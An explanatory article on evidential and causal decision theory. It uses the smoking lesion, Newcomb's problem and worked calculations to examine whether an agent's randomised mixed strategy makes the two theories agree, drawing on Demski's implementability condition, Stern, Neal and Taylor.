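# Randomised strategies and whether they separate an agent's act from other causes

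## Why does it matter whether an act is evidence or a cause?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. In most versions, the agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies that number by the probability of the outcome given the act, and adds up the products. The sum is the act's expected utility, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

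The words "given the act" cause trouble because an act changes some things in the world and is also a sign of other things that it does not change. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which is a way of putting off work and may also be a sign of bad air in the room. Closing the browser will not improve the air. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about whether someone deciding whether to look at the pictures should count the bad air as a reason not to. Philosophers have argued over questions of this kind since Robert Nozick published the most famous example in 1969.

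To test whether a drug works, researchers choose at random who gets it, so that taking the drug is no longer a sign of anything else about the patient. An agent that chooses its own act at random seems to run the same kind of trial on itself. If it does, its act is no longer a sign of hidden facts, and the two theories differ much less.

### Two ways to compute an expected utility

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by the outcomes the agent would expect on learning that the act is done:

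V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) u(o)

Here a is the act, o runs over the possible outcomes, u(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of o given a. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by the outcomes the agent would expect if something outside the act's usual causes brought it about:

U(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) u(o)

The symbol do(a) stands for an intervention, and its exact meaning depends on a causal graph. This is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows that run from causes to effects, never in a loop. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. Each node comes with probabilities for its values given the values of its parents, and multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. Everitt and colleagues work with a very small graph, in which a hidden state s influences both the act and the outcome,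 and the act influences the outcome too:

P(s, a, o) = P(s) P(a | s) P(o | s, a)

To intervene on the act, one strikes out the factor P(a | s), which amounts to cutting the arrow into the act, and puts the chosen value of a wherever else it occurs. Conditioning leaves all the factors in place. Summing over the hidden state then gives:

P(o | a) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) P(s | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) P(s)

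The right-hand sides differ only in their last term. An agent who follows EDT revises its belief about the hidden state based on the act it is considering, while an agent who follows CDT keeps the belief it already had.

Some versions of CDT don't use graphs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* covers several, including one based on conditionals ("if I did this, that would happen") and one based on hypotheses about how outcomes depend on acts. These versions recommend the same acts when their background assumptions hold. The graph version is the most convenient for questions about randomising, because a random device is easy to draw as one more node.

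### The smoking lesion

The standard test case comes from tobacco industry public relations. In the 1950s it became common knowledge that smokers get cancer far more often than other people. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts how tobacco companies defended their product by claiming that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. Because smoking does in fact cause cancer, Everitt and colleagues prefer a version with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Most philosophers have kept the smoking example and ask what a person should do if the companies' story were true.

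Suppose that half of all people have a lesion, L, which always causes a cancer that lowers their utility by 1,000 units. Nobody else gets this cancer, and smoking has no effect on it. The pleasure of smoking adds 10 units. The lesion also inclines people to smoke, so 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Statisticians call a factor like L, which influences both the act and something the agent cares about, a confounder.

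In a population of 1,000, 500 people have the lesion and 450 of them smoke. Of the 500 without it, 50 smoke. That makes 500 smokers, 90% of whom have the lesion, and 500 abstainers, 10% of whom have it. EDT uses these percentages, so smoking is worth 10 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −890 and abstaining is worth −0.1 × 1,000 = −100, and the agent should abstain. Under CDT, the probability of the lesion is 0.5 whatever the agent does, so smoking is worth 10 − 500 = −490 and abstaining is worth −500, and the agent should smoke.

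| | Smoke | Abstain | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, lesion unobserved | −890 | −100 | Abstain, by 790 |
| CDT, lesion unobserved | −490 | −500 | Smoke, by 10 |
| Either theory, lesion known to be present | −990 | −1,000 | Smoke, by 10 |
| Either theory, lesion known to be absent | 10 | 0 | Smoke, by 10 |

EDT favours abstaining by 790 because smoking gains 10 in pleasure but loses 800 as evidence of the lesion. The 800 is 1,000 times the gap between a 90% and a 10% chance of having the lesion. Any gap above one percentage point would make EDT favour abstaining. If 51% of people with the lesion smoked and 49% of the others did, the gap would be two points, and EDT would still favour abstaining.

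That seems odd to many people because, as the textbook explains, abstaining hides a piece of evidence from the agent and does nothing about the cancer. But defenders of EDT can question the percentages, which describe a population, while EDT uses the agent's own probabilities. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes a related point about a model in which the lesion affects neither people's decision theory nor their beliefs. In that model, the lesion can influence only people who follow neither EDT nor CDT, since everyone else's theory and beliefs already determine their act. So someone who decides by calculating expected utility has some reason to doubt that the figures for ordinary smokers apply to them.

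### The unobserved parent

The last two rows of the table show where the disagreement comes from. Suppose a scan reveals whether the agent has the lesion before it chooses. Both theories now favour smoking by 10, because smoking gives no further evidence about cancer. Vassend (2022) describes this as screening off in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*. One variable screens off a second from a third if, once the first is known, the second gives no information about the third. The lesion screens off smoking from cancer because people with the lesion have the same chance of cancer whether or not they smoke, and the same is true of people without it.

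The same holds in any causal graph. An intervention deletes exactly one factor from the product, the probability of the act given its parents. If the agent already knows the values of all those parents and then supposes a particular act, this factor is a fixed number, and it cancels when one rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Therefore

P(o | a, parents of a) = P(o | do(a), parents of a)

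and EDT and CDT assign every act the same value. The act must have some chance of happening given those parents, because nobody can condition on an event of probability zero; Everitt and colleagues impose this requirement on their agents' models for that reason. With that proviso, a conflict between the theories always needs a parent of the act that the agent cannot observe.

EDT can recommend smoking even if the agent cannot see the lesion itself. Suppose the lesion promotes smoking only by causing a craving, and the agent can tell whether it has the craving. Noticing the craving or its absence changes the probability of the lesion to some value p, and the act then gives no further evidence about the lesion. Smoking is worth 10 − 1,000p and abstaining −1,000p, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence of EDT. It fails if the lesion influences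 the act in a way the agent cannot feel. According to Vassend, such defences bring EDT into line with CDT by holding confounders fixed, even where their proponents would not describe it that way.

### Newcomb's problem

The example Nozick published came from the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor is usually right. The agent knows all this except the forecast, and nothing it does now can change what is in the box.

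Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates the expected payoffs for a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, and one-boxing stays ahead as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Under CDT, two-boxing is better by $1,000 at any accuracy, because the choice cannot change whether the million is there. The problem is structured like the smoking lesion. Something about the agent, such as its disposition to take one box or two, influences both the prediction and the act, and the agent cannot infer the prediction from its own character before choosing.

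Opinions divide far more evenly over Newcomb's problem than over smoking. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. One-boxers argue that people who take one box usually leave with a million, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that one-boxers get rich because the box was full, not because they decided well. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever was in it. Sjölander argues that the dispute can't be settled until someone says what it means for a decision theory to do well. He imagines a policy-maker who can make a whole population adopt one theory. With these prizes, the population then earns more under CDT than under EDT only if switching from EDT to CDT raises the probability that two-boxing is predicted by less than 0.001.

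Neal states that the simple calculations are valid only if, given the agent's act, nothing else it knows about itself affects how likely it thinks the forecast is to be right. Most presentations leave this assumption unstated. A philosophy student who knows that the predictor always expects philosophy students to take both boxes can infer that the opaque box is empty. One-boxing is then no longer evidence for her that the box contains a million, so EDT and CDT both favour two-boxing.

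### Letting a coin decide

Medical researchers face the smoking-lesion problem whenever their data come from people who chose for themselves. Schwarz (2017), in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, imagines that people who take a certain substance get a certain disease less often. The substance may protect them, or they may worry more about their health and so exercise more, and the exercise may protect them. To find out, researchers give the substance to some people and a placebo to others. If exercise was the real cause, the correlation should disappear, because the treatment group takes the substance on the researchers' instructions, which don't depend on how much anyone exercises.

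Experimenters usually form the groups by chance. If they toss a fair coin for each of the 1,000 people in the lesion example, and those who get heads smoke while those who get tails abstain, about 250 people with the lesion and 250 without it end up smoking. About half of the smokers and half of the abstainers then have the lesion. Ordinary conditioning on the trial's records gives −490 for smoking and −500 for abstaining, the same figures as CDT. Like do(a), the coin toss removes the arrow from the lesion to smoking, but it does so physically, and the only arrow into smoking now comes from the coin. The experimenters don't need to know that the lesion exists, because the toss breaks the link between smoking and every prior trait, measured or not. In a small trial, the groups can still differ by luck.

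Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the debate between EDT and CDT is about the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. On roughly this view, the two theories disagree about whether an agent's act resembles the free choice of an ordinary smoker or the assigned behaviour of a trial subject. Schwarz, following the philosopher Reuben Stern, objects that independence in the graph may not be enough. Suppose an agent gives two hypotheses equal probability. On the first, an intervention on its act and a good outcome each have a chance of 0.9, and on the second each has a chance of 0.1. Neither hypothesis connects the intervention with the outcome. But the intervention is evidence for the first hypothesis, so it raises the agent's probability for the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.82. Stern proposes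 computing expected utility separately under each causal hypothesis and then averaging the results, weighted by the agent's prior probabilities for the hypotheses.

The counterpart of the trial for a single agent is a mixed strategy, in which the agent assigns probabilities to the possible acts and a random device draws one. Game theorists use mixed strategies when being predictable is a disadvantage. A player of rock-paper-scissors who gives each move a probability of one third leaves the opponent no pattern to exploit. The smoking case has no opponent, and neither CDT nor EDT gives the agent a reason to randomise. Under CDT, a fair toss between smoking and abstaining is worth the average of the two, −495, which is less than smoking outright. Under EDT, the toss is also worth −495, provided that a readiness to toss coins is not itself a sign of the lesion, and this is much worse than the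 −100 for abstaining outright. But if the agent does toss and compares the acts as results of the toss, smoking is worth −490 and abstaining −500 under both theories.

Randomising works less well in Newcomb's problem, at least as Nozick set it up, because he stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal considers this restriction unmotivated and looks at what happens without it. Suppose half of the agents take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two kinds apart but can't foresee any draw. It predicts one-boxing for the agents at 0.8 and two-boxing for those at 0.2, and is right 80% of the time. An agent who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the million is in the box, whichever act the draw produces. Its choice of probabilities was evidence about the box, but the draw is not, so once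 the agent has made that choice, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under EDT as well as under CDT.

In a medical trial, however, the experimenters toss the coin, whereas an agent that randomises has to be its own experimenter. Its random device, and its willingness to do what the device dictates, are part of the same causal system as the lesion and the predictor. Schwarz warns that "intervention" is a technical term and that a genuine choice is not guaranteed to count as one. If an agent's disposition fully determines what it does, and the predictor errs only because it reads that disposition imperfectly, then the act has no independent source of variation. Random twitches in the agent's muscles would supply one, but the agent does not control its twitches. It seems that an agent can do to itself what the experimenter does to the patient, by tossing a coin and obeying it, only if nothing but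 the toss influences which act it performs.

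## What does it mean for randomisation to control for other factors?

A hidden factor such as the lesion may influence an agent's decision to randomise, the coin toss itself, or whether the agent follows the result. A useful definition of controlling for other factors has to rule out some of these influences and allow others.

Abram Demski calls the condition mixed-strategy implementability. In his LessWrong post *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (abramdemski, 2018), he describes it as the idea that the agent's randomisation is "successfully controlling for any factors other than those involved in the decision" to use its mixed strategy. Of the assumptions behind his argument that EDT and CDT agree, he finds this "the hardest one to swallow".

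### Implementability as a graph condition

The graph version has a decision node, D, and an act node, A. D is the mixed strategy the agent settles on, such as "smoke with probability 0.3, abstain with probability 0.7", and A is what the agent then does. An arrow runs from D to A, and if the strategy is d, the agent does act a with the probability d(a) that d assigns to it. Implementability is the assumption that D is the only parent of A.

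A rule called the causal Markov condition turns this statement about arrows into one about probabilities. In the version that Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, gives, two variables must be independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or they both cause something whose value one already knows. Any route from the act back to the lesion, or to a predictor, has to pass through D. Knowing D closes that route. So for any variable X that is not an effect of the act,

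P(A = a | D = d, X = x) = d(a)

and, equivalently, for every act that d gives some probability,

P(X = x | A = a, D = d) = P(X = x | D = d)

An agent that knows its own strategy learns nothing from its act about anything that the act does not bring about.

D can still have causes. Suppose everyone with the lesion settles on smoking with probability 0.9, everyone without it settles on 0.1, and everyone follows their device's result. Then 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the lesion, exactly as in the original smoking example. Implementability still holds, because everyone who settled on 0.9 has the lesion whether or not they smoke, and so the draw gives no further evidence about it. An act can therefore correlate strongly with a hidden factor even when implementability holds, provided that the factor influences the act only through the choice of strategy.

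The graph has no node for the coin, although the way it lands influences the act. Schwarz explains in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* that a causal model may omit some influences on a variable by folding them into an "error term", but only if that term is independent of the causes that the model does show. We can add the coin to the graph as a random number R between 0 and 1, with the agent smoking whenever R is below the probability in its strategy. Leaving R out is harmless if R has no connection with D, the lesion, or anything else that is not an effect of the act.

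Considering R shows two ways the lesion could influence the act. It might affect the device, for instance by making the hand that tosses the coin unsteady. Or the device might work perfectly, but the lesion might affect whether the agent obeys it, so that people with the lesion smoke even when the coin lands on "abstain". Either fault creates a path from the lesion to the act that bypasses D.

Stern defines an intervention on a variable as a cause of it that nothing else in the model influences and that can set it to any value. D doesn't qualify, since the lesion can influence which strategy the agent chooses. The draw R comes closer because, once the strategy is in place, it determines the act and can produce any act to which the strategy gives nonzero probability. If we follow Glymour and Meek in conditioning on whatever brings about the act, then under implementability the draw, rather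 than the decision, plays the role of an experimenter's intervention.

### Correlations with the draw

Other things may correlate with the random draw, however strongly, as long as they are effects of it. abramdemski describes an unfair game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move before making his own and so always wins. The opponent's move correlates perfectly with the agent's draw, but implementability still holds because the draw caused the opponent's move.

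In a variant of the game, the opponent puts his coin down first, out of sight, and a concealed magnet makes the agent's coin match it. The opponent would still win every round, so the agent could not tell the two games apart from the record of play alone. But the opponent's coin is now a second parent of A, so implementability fails. Tampering with the agent's random number generator breaks the condition in the same way. So does a predictor who has read the generator's internal state, because that state influences both the prediction and the act.

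Even with a perfect randomising device, the independence that implementability brings can also fail if the agent already knows something about an effect of its act. Stern's example is a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition, which is much worse for the baby. Suppose, with invented figures, that one baby in ten has the condition, and that a baby is underweight exactly when it has the condition or its mother smokes. The woman tosses a fair coin to decide whether to smoke. Before the oracle spoke, the chance of the condition was 10% whether she smoked or not. Now it is 10% if she smokes, but the condition is certain if she abstains. Her knowledge that the baby will be underweight links her act to the other possible cause. Stern calls such knowledge exotic evidence. The formulas above hold only for an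 agent that has none.

Stern's earlier objection, that two things can be independent on every causal hypothesis and still be linked in an agent's beliefs, applies to random devices too. If the agent doesn't know how its coin is biased, and the hypotheses about the bias also differ about the agent's health, then how the coin lands is evidence about the agent's health. To prevent this, the agent must be sure that the chance of act a is d(a) under every causal hypothesis it takes seriously. The draw is then not evidence for any hypothesis over another. Stern also explores a stricter remedy, the view that in a genuine choice all the options have equal chances just before the agent decides. An agent that randomises doesn't need equal chances, because chances of 0.9 and 0.1 work just as well if they are the same under every hypothesis.

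### Random-looking, balanced, unpredictable or chancy

People often describe a good random device in terms that sound like implementability but mean something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes chance, which belongs to a process, from randomness, which belongs to the sequence of outcomes the process produces. On one mathematical account of randomness, as the philosopher Thomas Icard explains in *Stanford Magazine*, an object is random to the extent that it has no short description. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a line, and the 500 with the lesion are scattered along it in no order that anyone could describe briefly. Everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The list of their acts is then exactly as patternless as the list of their lesions, even though smoking is completely confounded with the lesion.

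The list also has the right frequencies, with 500 smokers and 500 abstainers, and stricter tests of frequency would not expose the problem either. The encyclopedia's example of misleading frequencies is the Champernowne sequence, made by writing out the whole numbers in binary, one after another. In the long run, every string of digits appears as often as any other string of the same length, yet anyone who knows the rule can calculate any digit in advance. Conversely, a fair coin can land heads more than 700 times in 1,000 tosses. The resulting sequence has a shorter description and so is not random, although nothing interfered with the coin. Tests of pattern and frequency use only the acts, so to check for a leak from the lesion, one would need to compare the acts with the lesions.

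Eagle (2005) proposes in *Randomness is Unpredictability* that randomness is a special case of the unpredictability of a process. Unpredictability depends on what the predictor knows. The people in the line cannot see their lesions, so before acting they may be unable to predict their own acts better than a coin toss would, while a doctor with a scan could predict every one. Being unable to predict one's next act therefore doesn't show that the experiment is clean. A clean experiment doesn't require this inability either, since an agent that abstains with probability 0.99 can predict itself correctly 99 times in 100 and still satisfy implementability.

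The remaining option is physical chance, for which quantum mechanics supplies the best candidates. In the orthodox account, certain measurements of a particle's spin give one of two results with probability 0.5 each, and the result does not reflect any earlier fact about the particle. Suppose such an event, early in life, decides whether a person gets the lesion, and the lesion then decides whether the person smokes. The smoking results from a chance process but is still a perfect sign of the lesion. Chance is also not needed for a fair sample. As the encyclopedia points out, a researcher sampling incomes can pick everyone whose minute of birth ends in 7. This procedure involves no chance, and it works if the last digit of the birth minute is uncorrelated with income. An agent could likewise choose its act by the last digit of a stopwatch. It would not matter that physical laws determine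 the digit, provided that nothing the agent cares about was connected with it, apart from the effects of its act.

A definition from physics comes much closer. Physicists who test Bell inequalities, which limit how strongly distant particles can be correlated if local hidden properties fix their behaviour, assume that they choose their instrument settings freely. In *Free randomness can be amplified*, Colbeck and Renner (2011) call a variable free if it is uncorrelated with everything outside its causal future. Like implementability, this allows correlation only with effects. They also require every value of a perfectly free variable to be equally likely, which a mixed strategy does not need. Finally, implementability conditions on the strategy, whereas their definition does not condition on anything.

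Colbeck and Renner also define partial freedom. They call a variable ε-free if, whatever one learns about things it cannot cause, its probabilities stay within a distance ε of equal probabilities, where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, a random bit that agrees with some pre-existing bit three times in four is ε-free with ε = 1/4. An agent's randomisation can be imperfect to a similar degree, and we can use the smoking example to work out how much the imperfection matters.

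### How large a leak is too large?

The following calculation is this reference's own. As before, smoking adds 10 units, the lesion subtracts 1,000, and half of all people have the lesion. The agent's strategy is to let a randomising device select smoking with probability q. With probability k, the leak rate, the device has no effect, and the agent smokes if it has the lesion and abstains if it does not. Otherwise the device determines the act. The strategy is the same for people with and without the lesion, so the choice of strategy is not itself evidence of the lesion.

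At a 50:50 mixture,

P(L | smoke) = (1 + k)/2 and P(L | abstain) = (1 − k)/2

With a leak of 1%, 100 people in 10,000 smoke if they have the lesion and abstain if they don't. Fifty of them have it and smoke, and the other fifty abstain. The remaining 9,900 toss the coin. Of these, 4,950 smoke, and half of those smokers, 2,475, have the lesion. In total, 2,525 of the 5,000 smokers have the lesion, or 50.5%, compared with 49.5% of the abstainers.

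The gap between the two probabilities is k, so under EDT smoking beats abstaining by 10 − 1,000k. EDT is therefore indifferent at a leak of 1% and favours abstaining above that. Under CDT, smoking stays ahead by 10 at every leak rate. A leak of 80% reproduces the original population, in which 90% of smokers had the lesion and EDT favoured abstaining by 790. The 50:50 mixture is fixed here for illustration, and an agent need not settle on it.

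A randomising agent may have good reason to depart from 50:50, because frequently trying an inferior act would make its overall results worse. It can instead use exploration, giving that act a small probability, just enough that the act happens occasionally and the agent can observe the results. Suppose smoking is an exploratory act with q = 1%, and the leak rate is again 1%.

Suppose 10,000 of 20,000 people have the lesion. The leak makes 100 people with the lesion smoke and 100 without it abstain. Among the remaining 19,800, the draw assigns 1% of them to smoke, 99 with the lesion and 99 without. So 199 of the 298 smokers have the lesion. P(L | smoke) is about 0.67, while P(L | abstain) is still about 0.50. EDT now favours abstaining by about 160, whereas at the same leak rate it was indifferent when the mixture was even.

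| Probability of smoking in the mixture (q) | Leak rate (k) | P(L \| smoke) | P(L \| abstain) | EDT's preference for smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 10 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.525 | 0.475 | −40 |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.510 | 0.500 | about 0 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.668 | 0.497 | about −160 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.917 | 0.497 | about −410 |

The leak sends the same number of people to smoke whatever the mixture. When half the population smokes anyway, those people disappear in the crowd. When the draw hardly ever recommends smoking, they make up a large share of all smokers: about a third at q = 1%, and more than four fifths at q = 0.1%. If s is the overall proportion of people who smoke, including those who copy the lesion, the gap between the two probabilities of the lesion is

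P(L | smoke) − P(L | abstain) = k / (4s(1 − s))

At s = 1/2 the gap equals k. For small s it is roughly k/(4s), so it depends on the ratio of the leak to the smoking rate. With these payoffs, EDT agrees with CDT only if the gap is below one percentage point. For a rare act, the leak must therefore be below about 4% of the rate at which people perform the act.

A measure such as ε does not detect this. At a 50:50 mixture, a leak rate of k makes the act ε-free with ε = k/2, so Colbeck and Renner's example of a bit that matches another three times in four corresponds to a leak of 50%. Their measure suits their purpose, because ε limits the probability of ever noticing a difference from perfect freedom. But it adds up differences between probabilities, and evidence depends on their ratio. In the model, having the lesion always raises the probability of smoking by exactly k. With a leak of 1%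 and an even mixture, the probability rises from 0.495 to 0.505, so smoking is hardly evidence of the lesion. With the same leak and q = 1%, it rises from 0.0099 to 0.0199, so smoking is about twice as likely with the lesion as without it and is substantial evidence of the lesion.

The leak must therefore be small relative to the exploration rate. An agent that explores smoking 1% of the time needs a leak below about one occasion in 2,500 for EDT to keep favouring smoking. If the agent cuts exploration to 0.1% to reduce its losses from exploring, the limit falls to about one in 25,000.

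## How does the assumption make the two decision theories agree?

Suppose the leak rate is zero, so that nothing except the mixed strategy influences which act the agent performs. Abram Demski proved that under this assumption and three others, EDT and CDT accept exactly the same mixed strategies. The proof is short, but it is harder to say whether a real agent could satisfy the premises, and whether an agent that did would still be following EDT in any interesting sense.

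### Four premises and a proof

The agent in the theorem calculates an expected utility for each act and settles on a mixed strategy in the light of the results. The premises are:

1. Compatibility: the agent has a causal graph that includes D and A, and its probabilities fit the graph. CDT uses the arrows as well as the probabilities, and EDT uses the probabilities alone.
2. Exploration: every available strategy gives each act at least some minimum probability, such as 1%.
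3. Ratifiability: when the agent evaluates its acts, it knows which strategy d it has settled on.
4. Implementability: D is the only parent of A.

A strategy is consistent if an agent that knows it has settled on that strategy finds that every act with more than the minimum probability is among the best available. The theorem is that a strategy is consistent under EDT exactly when it is consistent under CDT.

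To prove it, let X be everything apart from D that the act does not influence, such as the lesion or the contents of a box, and let Y be all the effects of the act. By compatibility and implementability, the probability of a complete state of affairs is

P(x, d, a, y) = P(x, d) · d(a) · P(y | x, d, a)

An agent who follows EDT conditions on both the strategy and the act, which means dividing by P(d) · d(a). The factor d(a) cancels:

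P(x, y | a, d) = P(x | d) · P(y | x, d, a)

An agent who follows CDT strikes out the factor d(a), sets the act to a, and conditions on the strategy:

P(x, y | do(a), d) = P(x | d) · P(y | x, d, a)

The right-hand sides are identical, so E[U | a, d] = E[U | do(a), d] for every act. The two theories therefore give every act the same value, and so agree on which acts are best and which strategies are consistent.

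Compatibility lets both calculations start from the same product, and exploration ensures that d(a) is not zero, so the division is defined. Ratifiability allows the agent to condition on d. Implementability makes the act's factor equal to d(a), which does not depend on x. If something hidden also influenced the act, that factor would be P(a | d, x), and conditioning on the act would change the agent's beliefs about x.

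In the smoking example, an agent that knows its strategy gives the lesion the same probability whichever act the device selects, so smoking is better by 10 under both theories. If each act must have a probability of at least 0.01, the only consistent strategy under either theory is to smoke with probability 0.99. An agent that planned to abstain with probability 0.99 would still find smoking better by 10.

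The theories agree here because the assumption changes EDT's answer to CDT's. The same happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can read the agent's strategy but not foresee the draw, as in Neal's example. Both theories then favour taking both boxes. Demski accepts this result. He thinks that evaluating single acts is the wrong method for such problems, and that an agent who wants the million needs something else, such as a policy it would have chosen before the predictor looked.

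### Removing compatibility or implementability

Without compatibility, the two theories may be applied to different problems. Suppose someone gives a follower of CDT a graph in which the lesion affects smoking only through D, and gives a follower of EDT the original statistics, in which 90% of smokers have the lesion whatever strategy they settled on. CDT favours smoking by 10 and EDT favours abstaining by 790, but the statistics contradict the graph. Demski suspects that many informal comparisons of the theories contain this kind of mismatch. He concedes that agents with limited time to think will sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs, and that one could deny that every problem has a sensible causal structure, but he sets these cases aside.

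If only the implementability premise fails, EDT and CDT genuinely disagree. With a 1% leak and a 1% exploration rate, for example, the agent can know its strategy, explore, and have probabilities that fit the true graph, yet EDT favours abstaining by about 160 while CDT favours smoking by 10. The two theories also disagree, for the same reason, when a predictor foresees the draw itself.

### An agent unsure of its own strategy

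Now suppose implementability holds but the agent doesn't know its strategy. In the earlier population, people with the lesion smoke with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. If an agent can't tell which of these strategies it has adopted, its act is evidence about which one it was. Smoking raises its probability for the lesion to 90%, so the two theories conflict again, with EDT favouring abstaining by 790.

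Complete certainty about the strategy is more than the argument needs. In Demski's approximate version, the agent's true strategy is d*, and the agent rules out any strategy d for which ln d(a) differs from ln d*(a) by more than a small number δ for some act a. In other words, it knows the probability of each of its acts to within a factor of exp(δ). Given a hidden factor x, the probability of an act is an average of d(a) over the strategies that the agent considers possible, so it must lie within the same limits:

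exp(−δ) · d*(a) ≤ P(a | x) ≤ exp(δ) · d*(a)

For any two values x and x′ of the hidden factor, it follows that

P(a | x) / P(a | x′) ≤ exp(2δ)

By Bayes' rule, learning of the act multiplies the odds of x against x′ by this ratio. As δ shrinks, the ratio approaches 1, where the act gives no evidence about which is true.

With δ = 0.1, the limit is a factor of 1.22. Smoking could raise an even chance of the lesion to 55%, and abstaining could lower it to 45%, a ten-point gap that is easily enough for EDT to favour abstaining. With δ = 0.01, the gap stays just under one point and EDT still favours smoking. Because δ limits ratios, rare acts require very exact self-knowledge. An agent that smokes 1% of the time would have to know that the rate is between about 0.99% and 1.01%.

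If an agent always chooses the best act, a tiny difference between the values that EDT and CDT assign can reverse its choice. Demski therefore supposes that the agent's strategy changes continuously with its beliefs and matches ordinary maximising only when one act is better by more than a small margin. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that each theory has at least one consistent strategy, but the two theories' strategies need not be close. Demski claims only that one can design continuous rules for both theories that come arbitrarily close to any strategy the exact theorem allows.

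### Acts with zero probability

Exploration also prevents a different failure, which can arise when an agent is certain how it will act. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and is certain that it will take the $5. Under EDT, the value of taking the $10 depends on probabilities conditional on taking it, which the agent believes has probability zero. These conditional probabilities are undefined, so the agent can treat taking the $10 as worthless. It then takes the $5, which confirms its belief. CDT avoids the problem because computing P(o | do(a)) does not involve dividing by the probability of a.

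Such cases are common when an agent knows itself well. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) considers an agent that knows it will maximise CDT's expected utility and knows what it would choose after every observation it might make. In Newcomb's problem, this agent must already be certain that it will take both boxes, so EDT does not define a value for one-boxing and the two theories cannot disagree about it. Knowing one's strategy tends to remove the uncertainty that EDT requires, unless the strategy itself leaves every act possible.

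Forced exploration keeps every act possible, but it makes the agent do things that it believes are mistakes. Jessica Taylor found a way to avoid this. She noticed that the bad outcome with the banknotes disappears if the agent gives any positive probability to taking the $10, because its conditional expectations are then correct and it prefers the $10. Her construction, COEDT, gives the agent an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions of the form "is the probability of this, given that, above or below this number?" The questions may concern programs that consult the same oracle, including the agent, and the answers may be random.

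An oracle of this kind could still answer arbitrarily when the condition has probability zero. Taylor therefore accepts only oracles that are the limit of a sequence in which every possible set of answers has positive probability. She used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such oracles exist and remain accurate about themselves. At every point in the sequence, the agent has some chance of taking either note, so the comparison is well defined and favours the $10. In the limit, the agent takes the $10 with certainty and never has to take the $5 as an experiment. Game theorists use a similar idea, trembling-hand equilibrium, to discard strategies that make sense only if nobody ever makes a mistake.

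Demski replaces the exploration premise with a limit. When an act has probability zero, EDT gives it the limit of the values it has under strategies that make it less and less likely. EDT and CDT assign the act equal values under each of these strategies, so their values are also equal in the limit.

A leak has a larger effect here, however. If the exploration rate falls to zero while the leak stays at 1%, the only people who still smoke are those the lesion causes to smoke. Smoking then becomes conclusive evidence of the lesion, and EDT favours abstaining by about 490. The theories agree in the limit only if the leak shrinks to zero faster than the exploration rate does.

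Taylor also found a fault unrelated to leaks. Suppose one part of an agent can either end the game with a payoff of 0 or pass control to a second part, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. The second part may always choose 1/2 because, along the sequence leading to the limit, the first part is more likely to end the game when the second would choose 1. This threat has probability zero in the limit, but because of it the agent still gets only half of the available payoff. Taking a limit ensures that conditional expectations exist, but not that the agent behaves sensibly in cases with probability zero.

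### From tickles to mixed strategies

Demski regards his proofs as versions of the tickle defence, in which a craving or other inner sign screens off the act from its hidden cause. Ellery Eells developed the defence in the early 1980s. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Eells's version does not need a craving. Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Anyone who knows their own beliefs and desires therefore has a "metatickle", and they learn nothing more about the cause from their act.

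Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes the key step as P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & ¬C), where T describes the agent's beliefs and desires and C is the common cause. Demski's proof uses implementability to get the same equation, with the known strategy D in place of T. Eells had to make a similar assumption, because knowing T would not be enough if the cause could also change the agent's decision rule. He supposed that an agent's training and general make-up would overwhelm any such influence.

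Richard Jeffrey wanted people to judge their options as they would once they had made up their minds, and he called an act ratifiable if it would still look best then. In the definition Skyrms uses, U(B | A) is the value CDT gives to act B once the agent has learned that it will do A. Act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. In Newcomb's problem, someone who expects to take one box believes the million is there and would gain $1,000 by taking both, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

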